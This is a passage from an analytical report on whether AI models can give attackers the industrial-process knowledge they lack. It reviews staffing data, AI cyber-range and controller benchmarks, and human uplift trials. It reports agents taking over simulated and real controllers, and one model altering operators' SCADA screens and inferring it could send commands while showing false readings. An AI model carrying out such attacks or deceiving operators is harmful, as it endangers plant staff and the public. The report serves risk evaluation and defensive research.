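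A network specialist who wants to move into industrial security can start with commercial courses, which typically last about a week. Christopher writes in SANS Institute's *The 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* that SANS had no courses specific to industrial control systems when it held its first industrial security summit two decades earlier. It now has seven, from foundations through monitoring and incident response to penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Courses like these teach people to recognise industrial equipment, and the advanced ones include hands-on practice with industrial systems. None of SANS's one-line descriptions of the seven mentions how a particular type of industrial process behaves.

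The list of knowledge that Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University drew up with 14 practitioners goes further, including engineering diagrams, types of process, control methods, industrial protocols and the common ways pumps, breakers and similar equipment fail. Someone who has learned how equipment fails can begin to predict what a disturbance will do, so a good course based on this list would teach the third layer, understanding a type of process. It could teach little of the fourth, because no general course can cover a plant the student has not seen.

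The laboratory's hiring advice suggests how long it takes to master both sides. The laboratory considers the engineer the most important member of an industrial security team and recommends at least five years' experience in each of industrial automation, IT and cybersecurity. That would take 15 years one field at a time, though one job can count towards more than one field. The advice describes an ideal recruit, and the 14 practitioners who helped to define the field had much less experience of combining the two trades. They averaged about six years in industrial work, two in cybersecurity and two in industrial cybersecurity. The laboratory later ran a workshop called *Developing Industrial Cyber Personnel Instead of Chasing Purple Unicorns* (2022). "Purple unicorn" is recruiters' slang for a candidate with an almost impossible combination of skills.

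The guide recommends one or two engineers per facility or per type of facility, but at least one technician at every facility. This makes sense if an engineer's understanding of water treatment carries over from one plant to the next, while site knowledge has to come from someone on site. The guide also calls the technician's job a "fantastic foundation" for every other role in industrial security. That suggests plant staff can learn network skills at least as well as network staff can learn about plants, and the same may be true of attackers. A resentful technician who asks a language model how to get through an office network wants the same combination of skills as an intruder who asks it how a pump works, but the technician already has the half that is harder to learn from text.

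Plants are also losing knowledge that comes only from experience. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, says he has seen plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer had the engineer who knew why it was set up that way. During an outage, staff had to work out how their own process functioned. An intruder would find such a plant hard to understand, since the reasons for its setup are neither written down nor remembered by staff. But the plant would recover slowly, so an intruder who understood very little could still cause a long stoppage.

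### What an unfilled job measures

An unfilled job shows that nobody suitable accepted the work at that location and salary. The skill may be rare, but it may also be that the pay is low or the plant is remote.

GAO's figures reflect budgets and regulation as well as a lack of experts. CISA's OT response team was small partly because it lacked money and approved posts, and officials had asked for more of both. The 447 unmet requests for design reviews partly reflect a change in regulation, because requests rose after another agency required some pipeline and railway owners to have their OT designs reviewed. CISA also said that some of those who applied were not eligible.

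Broader estimates are even harder to interpret. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industrial Cybersecurity Community Of Practice (ICSCOP)* cites a figure from CyberSeek, a source of data on cybersecurity jobs, that more than 90% of national needs for control-system security staff are unmet. The page does not explain how CyberSeek defined a need, and a different definition could change the percentage enormously.

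SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of almost 1,000 practitioners, managers and recruiters across all of cybersecurity. Asked which was the bigger problem, 60% said not having the right staff and 40% said not having enough staff. A year earlier, the two answers were only four percentage points apart. The skills of a whole profession are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the answers probably also reflect new demands from employers, including AI skills.

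Employers may also be making the combination rarer by keeping IT and OT staff apart. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 74% said they had not integrated their IT and OT security operations, and 44% of those blamed differing priorities, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). People who rarely work together have few chances to learn each other's work, so some of the shortage may come from how companies organise their staff rather than from how hard the material is to learn.

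### From defenders to attackers

Even an exact count of qualified defenders would be a poor guide to how many attackers know enough to cause harm, because an attacker needs to understand only one way a plant can fail. Much of Idaho National Laboratory's list, such as regulations, protective clothing and safe working procedures, is of little use to someone sending commands from another country. But attackers usually cannot ask the plant's staff for help, so they may need a deeper understanding of the few things that matter to the attack.

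In the laboratory's guide, the job most like an attacker's is that of the researcher, who looks for weaknesses that could have physical consequences. The guide lists a degree in computer science as a qualification, but not plant experience. It describes the researcher as working alone much of the time and bringing in experts when necessary. So even among defenders, the person who looks for ways to cause physical harm does not have to be an engineer if they can consult one.

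Attackers can make the same arrangement, and some of the groups behind past attacks probably did. As an invented example, suppose a country has 20,000 skilled intruders, 50,000 control engineers and only 100 people who are both. If one engineer in a thousand were willing to help an attack, there would be 50 possible advisers, and each could advise several teams. The number of people with both skills would then matter much less than the number of engineers willing to help, which no staffing survey measures.

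Working in pairs is hard, however, because the engineer has to understand what the intruder can reach, and the intruder has to know which facts the engineer needs. Legitimate companies find this difficult even when both people work for the same employer. A criminal gang also has to approach a stranger who might call the police, whereas a government can assign an engineer to the team or divide the work between groups. Help Net Security reports that SYLVANITE, a group that specialises in breaking into industrial organisations, passed its access to VOLTZITE, one of the groups Dragos found copying engineering files. The scarcity of people with both skills therefore probably matters most to small gangs and people working alone. A language model would also be most useful as an adviser to these attackers, if its advice were good enough, because they would not have to recruit anyone.

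Attackers can also get round the shortage by recruiting an employee or contractor who knows the site. SANS found that many organisations depend on one or two veterans, which suggests that an attacker might need to recruit only one person. Employees can also give attackers information without realising it. In late 2024 and early 2025, KAMACITE sent deceptive emails to engineers and suppliers' staff in Europe and kept up long conversations with them in the industry's vocabulary. Help Net Security does not report what the group learned this way. A language model could help an outsider imitate that vocabulary, even if it could not explain how the plant works.

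The shortage also weakens the defence. In the 2026 SANS survey, organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Tight budgets and poor visibility of the network probably explain part of the decline, but a plant where nobody understands both network security and the plant itself is likely to take longer to recognise a strange reading as an attack. An intruder with more time to explore can make more mistakes and needs less knowledge at the start. The shortage could therefore make attacks easier, but it could also make them rarer by limiting the attackers, and the surveys don't show which effect is larger.

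A third of organisations in the 2026 survey are deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The most common investment, at 42%, is in detecting threats and unusual activity as they happen. Software can flag an odd reading without being able to explain the process behind it, so these purchases are little evidence that AI is doing an engineer's job. If AI were replacing scarce experts in plants, that would hint that it could replace them for attackers too.

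The staffing data support the claim that few people are good at both network security and plant engineering, and that becoming good at both usually takes years of work. They cannot show how many attackers this holds back, because employers have no way of knowing how many capable intruders want to damage a plant but have no engineer to ask, or how many of those would go ahead if they had one.

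## What AI models do when tested on industrial control systems

A language model can replace the engineer an attacker lacks only if it knows something about industrial equipment and can apply that knowledge. Researchers can test both in a laboratory. Recent scores range from about one step out of seven to eight objectives out of eight, largely because the tasks were so different. The information researchers gave the model at the start matters as much as the score, because the model did not have to know or find out anything stated in the task description.

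### Real controllers and simulated processes

PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, comes closest to testing for a physical effect. They connected four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of four processes. The controllers and their network traffic were real. The simplest process was a single tank, the hardest was a set of four linked tanks, and the other two involved heating. Five AI models each made three attempts at each of the 16 pairings of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs.

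Each run began with the attacker already inside the network. The agent had the controller's address, a description of the process and an objective, such as keeping a tank above a certain level. It also had live readings from the process, public software for industrial protocols and general advice on experimenting, such as changing one thing at a time. It had to work out which protocol the controller used and what the controller's variables meant. It had an hour and up to 100 actions to achieve the objective and hold it for 30 seconds.

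The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31%. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how far the agents got in the other 165. In 98 of them, the agent never obtained usable data from the controller. In five more, it could read data but never changed anything the process used. In the remaining 62, it did change something the process used but could not hold the objective for long enough. In about 62% of the failures, then, the agent never influenced the process.

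Communicating with controllers and the process stage that followed were about equally hard for the models. Of all 240 runs, 43% failed before they could affect the process, and 45% of the remaining 137 failed afterwards. More runs failed at the first stage because fewer reached the second. Some failures may have had nothing to do with ability, because Zhou and colleagues counted a model's refusal to take part as an unsuccessful run.

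How often agents could communicate with a controller depended heavily on which controller it was. Agents read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider controller in 58, but from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers in only 12 each. This fits the idea that models do best with equipment people have written a lot about. However, each manufacturer's protocol ran on only one controller, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the protocol, the device and the available software.

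In a further 60 runs, the agents faced a software controller that used Modbus, the same protocol as the Schneider device. All 60 reached the process and 30 (50%) achieved the objective. With the real controllers, 55% of the runs that reached the process achieved the objective. Easier communication therefore got more agents to the process but did not make them better at controlling it.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved the objective in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together achieved it in 37 of 192. Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures came before it could affect the process. In runs where the model could affect the process, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40 and the others in 37 of 97. GPT-5.5's results are a better guide than the average to what a capable attacker could use, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

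### Understanding or trial and error

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, but it may have done so by experimenting rather than by understanding tanks and heaters. It could change a value, look at the readings and try something else, with no penalty for a wrong change. Successful runs took a median of 42 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers once needed knowledge of the target in advance, but that capable agents are becoming able to recover it as they go along.

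The researchers confirmed that the simulated plants never reached the target state when left alone. Comparing the agents with a program that makes random changes would be more informative, because it would help show how much of the agents' success came from understanding the process.

Green and colleagues describe the slow work of matching a controller's memory entries to pumps and sensors, and one PLCBench result bears on this task. The controller accepted a change from the agent in 141 runs, and in 137 of those the agent changed at least one variable that the process used. It typically did so within about 18 actions. This is impressive, but the controllers ran small programs written for the test, and a working plant's controllers would probably have many more variables. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the measure records only which variables the agent changed. An agent could change a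 relevant variable without knowing what it was.

The agents did better when they could see more of the process. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs with additional readings, including the state of the control loop. Among runs that reached the process, the share that achieved the objective rose from 44% to 64%. The agents could already communicate with the controller in all 90 runs, so the extra readings did not help with that. The improvement suggests that live plant data is very useful to an agent that can act on it, and that the models' general knowledge of tanks and heaters did not include everything they needed.

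The models had more trouble with complicated processes. Among the runs that reached the process, 25 of 34 succeeded with the single tank but 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks, where the agent had to raise the level in one tank while keeping another within a narrow band. Refineries and large waterworks have far more interacting parts than the four-tank system.

Experimenting in this way would be conspicuous at a real plant. In 115 runs, the agent held the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds, and in 40 of those it never achieved the full objective. An operator might have noticed any of the 115 and intervened, but the test had no operators. The objectives could be met before the process reached the level that triggered the most drastic automatic protection, so an agent could succeed without necessarily defeating that protection. The test also did not simulate damage to equipment,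 so a successful run shows that an agent can push a small process into a bad state for half a minute, but not that it can break a pump.

Zhou and colleagues also told the agents what would be harmful, whereas the engineers had to decide that themselves for Idaho National Laboratory's fictional pumping station. PLCBench is therefore a good test of whether agents can handle controllers, but only a partial test of whether they understand a type of process. Zhou and colleagues work at universities in China and Britain and do not appear to be selling anything related to the results.

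### Seven steps to a cooling tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are isolated simulations of networks. A model has to complete a chain of steps to get from its first foothold to a final target. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

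Scores on Cooling Tower rose quickly in the first half of 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, tested seven models released up to February. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish, although it was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That appears to be the latest published result for the range.

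AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions against treating the April failure as evidence that plant knowledge is hard for AI, because the model got stuck on the IT parts of the range. GPT-5.5 also got stuck on the IT parts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so neither model failed because it didn't understand the cooling tower.

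The success in May is just as hard to interpret. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, so it may simply have become better at getting through office networks. The earlier version might have managed the industrial steps equally well if it had reached them.

A range score may not measure plant knowledge, because the steps come in a fixed order. A model that knew everything about cooling towers would still score one if it could not complete the second step. The average therefore shows little about how models would handle the later steps until they regularly reach them. The designers also choose the target in advance, so a model might complete the final step by finding the right control and changing it, without predicting how the water would respond.

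Some models may also stall because they cannot sustain a long plan. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July post about models whose files anyone can download, AISI says that a model's progress through a range does not show whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost its way in a long task.

The three completed runs still show that one model could get from a first foothold to an industrial target without human help. AISI describes the networks in its ranges as small and undefended, so the result does not show that the model could do this at a well-protected plant.

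In AISI's paper, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, also improved performance by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this benefit. In July, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models. An attacker who knows nothing about plants could therefore buy some improvement, at least on tasks like these.

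AISI's newest range has no industrial part, but its results are relevant to the IT steps that models failed to get past in April. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company whose network AISI built with strong protections and no deliberate route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Still, models this capable would probably get through Cooling Tower's IT steps more often, which would make Cooling Tower a better test of the industrial steps.

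### Reading a substation and operating it

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, April 2026) tests reading about equipment separately from operating it. Its 81 tasks are about digital substations, where devices that protect and switch the power grid communicate over a network. In 30 tasks, a model answers questions about configuration files, for instance by listing the equipment or finding a particular protection function. Another 30 are about recorded network traffic. In the other 21, the model has to act on a simulated device, for instance by changing the state of a particular breaker. Each task gives the model the files, the recordings or the device's address, and an explicit objective.

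The best of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 86% of the tasks overall, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, solved 43%. The stronger models used configuration files to answer simple questions about the substation's equipment almost perfectly, but they were much less reliable when they had to act. Without specialised tools, GPT-5.1 scored 96% on the configuration files but 60% on the live tasks, where the other four models scored between 26% and 48%. The models got the terminology of the substation standard right, but they often tried to change read-only values.

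Most of this weakness disappeared when Keppler and colleagues gave the models software that handled the protocol details. GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose to 98%, and even GPT-5 nano's rose from 40% to 57%. People who understood the protocols had to build those tools, but anyone can use them afterwards. Langner expected something similar of packaged attack software in 2013, but a model with good tools can also choose among them.

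The configuration files are the most useful part of the test for judging what a model could do with stolen documents. They came from real hardware, and each describes how particular equipment is arranged, so they contain some of the site knowledge an intruder would need. The scores suggest that models can already extract such facts well. But the files were correct, and the models did not have to decide whether a file still matched the substation.

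CritBench does not measure understanding of the grid. A live task counts as solved if the simulated device records the right change, and the test does not simulate electricity. Opening a breaker would therefore score the same whether it would black out a town or have no effect because power could take another route. Keppler and colleagues at Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have published their code, so other researchers can repeat the test on newer models.

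### Attack plans from a list of possible actions

The security company Frenos published results in October 2026 that seem to show the best models easily planning attacks on plants. According to Key4biz's Italian news report *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos gave the models information about a target, the access an attacker already had, the actions available and a goal. The models had to put the actions into a workable order, and a simulator checked whether the plan would reach the goal.

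Frenos tested ten models in 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three frontier models (the most advanced models from leading developers) succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, and three other frontier models in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best downloadable model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American downloadable model in 5.2%. Sabin (2026), in the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, calls only the three lower-scoring models of these six "frontier" when listing the results, but Key4biz's account of the research describes all six as frontier models.

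The gap between the two groups is surprisingly wide. If all six models learned about plants from roughly the same public text, it seems unlikely that three of them know several times as much as the others. Some models may have refused the task more often or struggled with the format. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot easily check.

The high scores are also weaker evidence of plant knowledge than they look, because someone who already has a list of feasible actions at a plant has much of what an engineer would have provided. Frenos tested whether models could connect those actions logically, a skill that is useful to an attacker and that network specialists already practise. The models still made mistakes that a competent reviewer might catch. They sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have, according to *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure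 attacks in 90% of attempts*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the company had used a relatively simple setup and that better tools might raise the scores. This is plausible, given how much tools helped in CritBench. But Frenos has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells simulated attacks that look for weaknesses in industrial networks (*Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, a press release republished in CIO Influence).

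### A model factory and a robotic arm

In a test it reported on 6 October 2026, Booz Allen gave the models much less to start with. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that represents a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight objectives the company set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes.

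Help Net Security says the models received only the boundaries of the networks to examine. InfoCom's Greek report, *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), says they also received general directions, but no technical documents or advanced guidance on OT. It adds that Booz Allen used two models from leading developers and declined to name them. Either way, the models had to find and identify the equipment themselves, so this is a much better test of that ability than PLCBench or the Frenos exercise.

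The models did well when tested on industrial control systems. One identified a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, as critical to safety. In another task, a model had to alter what operators saw on their SCADA screens. It first edited the wrong version of the display, noticed that nothing had changed, and then found the version in use. It also found that the SCADA software had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. The model reported that it could send commands to the PLCs while showing operators false information. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that the model inferred this and did not demonstrate it on a real operator.

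The AI assistants that Wylie and Forescout tried depended on expert guidance. Booz Allen's tasks were easier in one important respect, because its models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Many real plants are open to the same simple methods, so the result is relevant to attackers who want to shut one down.

People were also involved throughout. According to InfoCom, the models needed approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect. This was a sensible precaution, but an operator who understands the equipment can also stop a model's mistakes from ruining the attempt. Help Net Security does not report how often the operators refused or how many attempts each objective took, so completing eight out of eight objectives could mean that the models succeeded reliably or only that they achieved each objective at least once.

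The physical tasks also required little understanding of an industrial process. A robotic arm goes where its controller sends it, and the agent could read the arm's limits and protected zones from the system before moving it. No task in the published accounts required a model to predict how heat or pressure would build up after a change, or which protection would act first. Some protections did interfere. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

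Booz Allen sells Vellox Labs Guile as a defence against AI-powered attacks, so it benefits if customers find these results alarming. It also chose the objectives, built the laboratory and judged the outcome. The test used real equipment and produced specific findings, which makes it more persuasive than unexplained scores, but it would be much stronger evidence if someone independent repeated it.

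*Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that Anthropic's partners at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could find weaknesses before attackers did. Claude made this much faster. A simulated water plant is a better setting than a robotic arm for studying process knowledge, but the specialists here used the model to speed up their own work. That is weak evidence about what the model could supply to someone who knew nothing about water treatment.

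Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in showing that Claude helps defenders. The company also acknowledges that AI could let more attackers target critical infrastructure, which is less convenient for it to say.

### The layers that remain untested

These tests give good evidence that models can recognise industrial equipment and increasingly good evidence that they can handle controllers. They do not show that models lack process knowledge, because most of the tests gave models little chance to use it or let them make up for gaps by experimenting.

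A direct test of the third layer would prevent the model from experimenting. Researchers could describe a pumping station to a model and ask what would happen if a pump stopped suddenly, how soon, and which protection would act first. They could compare the answers with a reliable engineering simulation. Some questions should be impossible to answer from the description, because a model that guesses confidently would mislead someone who cannot check its answers. The test requires no attack, and the questions could come from ordinary safety reviews.

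Site knowledge is harder to test because laboratory systems rarely have the changes and workarounds that build up in a plant over years. PLCBench agents had to find which variables mattered, and the models in Booz Allen's test had to map an unfamiliar network, so both tests covered the part of site knowledge that is visible from a computer. A fuller test would include drawings that no longer match the plant, a valve that staff work by hand, and operators who react when something looks wrong. In a real attack, either the model or the attacker would have to detect that the drawings were unreliable.

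Studies need human participants to measure how much models help a less knowledgeable person. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* had 157.

| Test | Recognising equipment | Handling controllers | Understanding a type of process | Knowing the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCBench (Zhou and colleagues) | Hardly tested, since the agent received the controller's address | Tested: 142 of 240 runs obtained usable data | Partly tested: 75 of 137 runs that reached the process succeeded, with the objective supplied and repeated tries allowed | Only which variables the process used |
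| Cooling Tower (AISI) | No separate score | No separate score | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| CritBench (Keppler and colleagues) | Tested, with high scores for the stronger models | Tested: GPT-5.1 solved 60% of live tasks without special tools and 98% with them | Unmeasured | Only reading accurate configuration files |
| Frenos (Key4biz) | Unmeasured, since the models received information about the target | Plans only | Unmeasured, since the models received the possible actions | Unmeasured |
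| Booz Allen (Help Net Security) | Tested, with little information supplied | Tested, with human approval of risky actions | Unmeasured | Only what the models could discover over the network |
| Water plant simulation (Anthropic) | No separate score | No separate score | Unmeasured, since specialists ran the exercise | Unmeasured |

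## Whether people with AI access do better than people without it

A model's test scores do not show how much better people do with its help. A model that scores well on questions about pumps might still be little use to someone who asks it the wrong question or believes a wrong answer. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign AI access by chance, so the most able people are unlikely to all end up in one group.

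No published trial appears to have measured whether AI helps people plan or carry out an attack on an industrial process. The study with the closest setting, *Managing the unexpected* (2025), examined how 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, responded to alarms in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The researchers gave four groups different levels of technical support. The participants already had engineering training and were trying to keep the plant safe, so their results show little about what a network specialist could do to a plant.

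Researchers have run large trials on other dangerous subjects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared a new model with ordinary internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. More than 2,000 people registered, and the study produced 527 usable teams of non-specialists. A shortage of willing participants is therefore unlikely to explain why nobody has run a similar trial on plant knowledge. For now, the evidence has to come from trials in other fields.

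### RAND's trial of chatbots

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the most relevant trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute. Its 157 participants tried to break into computer systems, half of them with AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks all concerned IT and covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

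RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each of which presented a complete operation as a series of questions.

AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, so chance could plausibly explain the differences RAND saw. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. But if about half of the participants were novices, RAND compared roughly 39 novices with AI to 39 without, and chance alone can produce an 18-point difference between groups that small. RAND calls the evidence that novices gained more than technical participants "limited".

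These results do not show that AI was useless. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so the pass rates on those chains cannot show whether it helped people get partway through.

RAND did find signs that AI helped people get started. It helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, and thinks AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Those differences were not statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

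The models' safeguards also hindered RAND's participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Someone with an unrestricted model might have gained more, or at least wasted less time.

### Expert in one half, novice in the other

A network specialist who wants to damage a pumping station fits neither of RAND's tiers. The specialist is at least as capable as RAND's technical participants in the office network, and may gain little from a chatbot there, but is a novice at predicting how the water will behave.

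Applying the 5-point figure to the first half of the job and the 18-point figure to the second could understate how much AI helps a network specialist. RAND's novices were new to the whole task, whereas a network specialist already knows how to use technical tools, read unfamiliar documentation and keep going after a failure. This experience could make a model's engineering advice much more useful to the specialist than to a beginner.

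The specialist could also gain less than RAND's novices did, because someone planning an attack on a plant usually gets no warning that advice is bad. RAND used "capture the flag" challenges, in which people attack deliberately vulnerable systems and usually prove success by finding a hidden piece of text (the flag). A participant who follows bad advice finds no flag and knows to try something else.

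According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a truly representative group of participants is "probably impossible" to assemble for this kind of study, and most studies are likely to use college students. Students who know neither network intrusion nor plant operations would be easier to recruit than experienced intruders, but they would not represent attackers who have network skills and lack plant knowledge.

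Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, studied skilled professionals doing part of someone else's job, which is closer to the specialist's position. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, describe the experiment, which Bojinov worked on. It took place at IG, a British financial technology company where web analysts regularly write articles for the website. The researchers compared the analysts with marketing specialists, whose work is related, and with data scientists and software developers, whose work is not. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tool and some without.

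With AI, both groups of outsiders produced outlines as good as the web analysts'. The marketing specialists' finished articles were also about as good, but those of the data scientists and developers were worse. Interviews revealed that the technical staff had often spoiled the AI's drafts by cutting things whose purpose they did not recognise. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

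If plants are similar, a network specialist with AI could produce a convincing outline of an attack but get the details wrong, perhaps by dropping a step that seemed unnecessary. The risk probably depends on the kind of plant knowledge involved. Controllers run programs and communicate over networks, so they are fairly close to what a network specialist already knows, but the behaviour of steam or water is much less familiar. The comparison with marketing copy is loose, though, because copy depends on taste, while physical questions usually have right answers. Someone who followed a right answer without editing it would not need an engineer's judgement.

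Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, provide better evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague from another field. They randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced balanced proposals.

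An attacker who cannot recruit an engineer would want this kind of help, but the experiment is better evidence that AI would improve a network specialist's plan on paper than that the plan would succeed. The participants were all professionals in the business they were proposing ideas for, and a product proposal can be good without anyone having to make it work.

### The agents that replaced the participants

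RAND's trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model access. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when processes froze.

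The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. Both changes probably mattered, but the retest does not show how much each contributed. In the trial, participants had to decide what to ask, understand the reply, act on it and notice when something had gone wrong. An agent does all of that itself, so the person has far fewer chances to waste the model's knowledge.

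An AI agent that can finish a job alone blurs the distinction between helping a person and replacing one. Its user needs only enough skill to start the job, so a novice may do as well as an expert. The measured uplift from AI access would be enormous, even though the novice would have learned almost nothing.

However, no novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible given how little the researchers did, but a beginner might give up early or interrupt an agent that was on the right track, just as the technical staff at IG interfered with good drafts. One model also used progress that another had already made on a system, so not every success started from nothing. Nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues think challenges of this kind may soon be too easy to be informative,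 and want future tests to include active defenders.

The retest covers only the network half of the job, which a network-skilled attacker could already do. A $20 agent saves this attacker time but supplies no plant knowledge. It could matter more to a resentful plant employee, who knows the plant but lacks network skills. On present evidence, AI may be better at supplying network skills than plant knowledge.

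The best model's results in PLCBench, the test by Zhou and colleagues, suggest that agents might also come to do more of the engineer's half of the work. But the RAND challenges had definite solutions that the agent could recognise on finding them, and no trial has tested how well a network specialist would judge an agent's plan for a plant.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

A biology study offers a better test of whether written advice helps people do physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned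 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff taught them safety but not laboratory technique, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their questions.

The AI group did no better at completing the core sequence of three tasks. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) succeeded, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). But AI seemed to help people get further, since a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier.

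Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. They had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. So few people completed it that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

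Part of the problem was that beginners could not tell good advice from bad. In a task that involved choosing materials, the models often got the details wrong. AI users submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials about as often. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the study, the AI group grew less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

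The biology trial may understate how much AI could help a network specialist, because a network attack does not require manual dexterity or the ability to recognise healthy cells. In another respect the trial overstates the help, because participants could repeat a task as often as they liked and see from the results when they had made a mistake, while an intruder cannot make many mistakes on a live plant unnoticed. The materials task is probably the best parallel for plant knowledge, because success depended on specific details that a beginner could not check. AI users were faster at that task but no more accurate.

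*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices with and without AI on computer tasks instead of laboratory work. For one difficult task, the researchers gave participants the published paper it was based on, which they think probably reduced the measured benefit of AI. AI helps novices partly by finding the right source. An intruder who has already stolen a plant's drawings needs less of that help and depends more on the model's ability to explain them.

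### Reading unfamiliar programs

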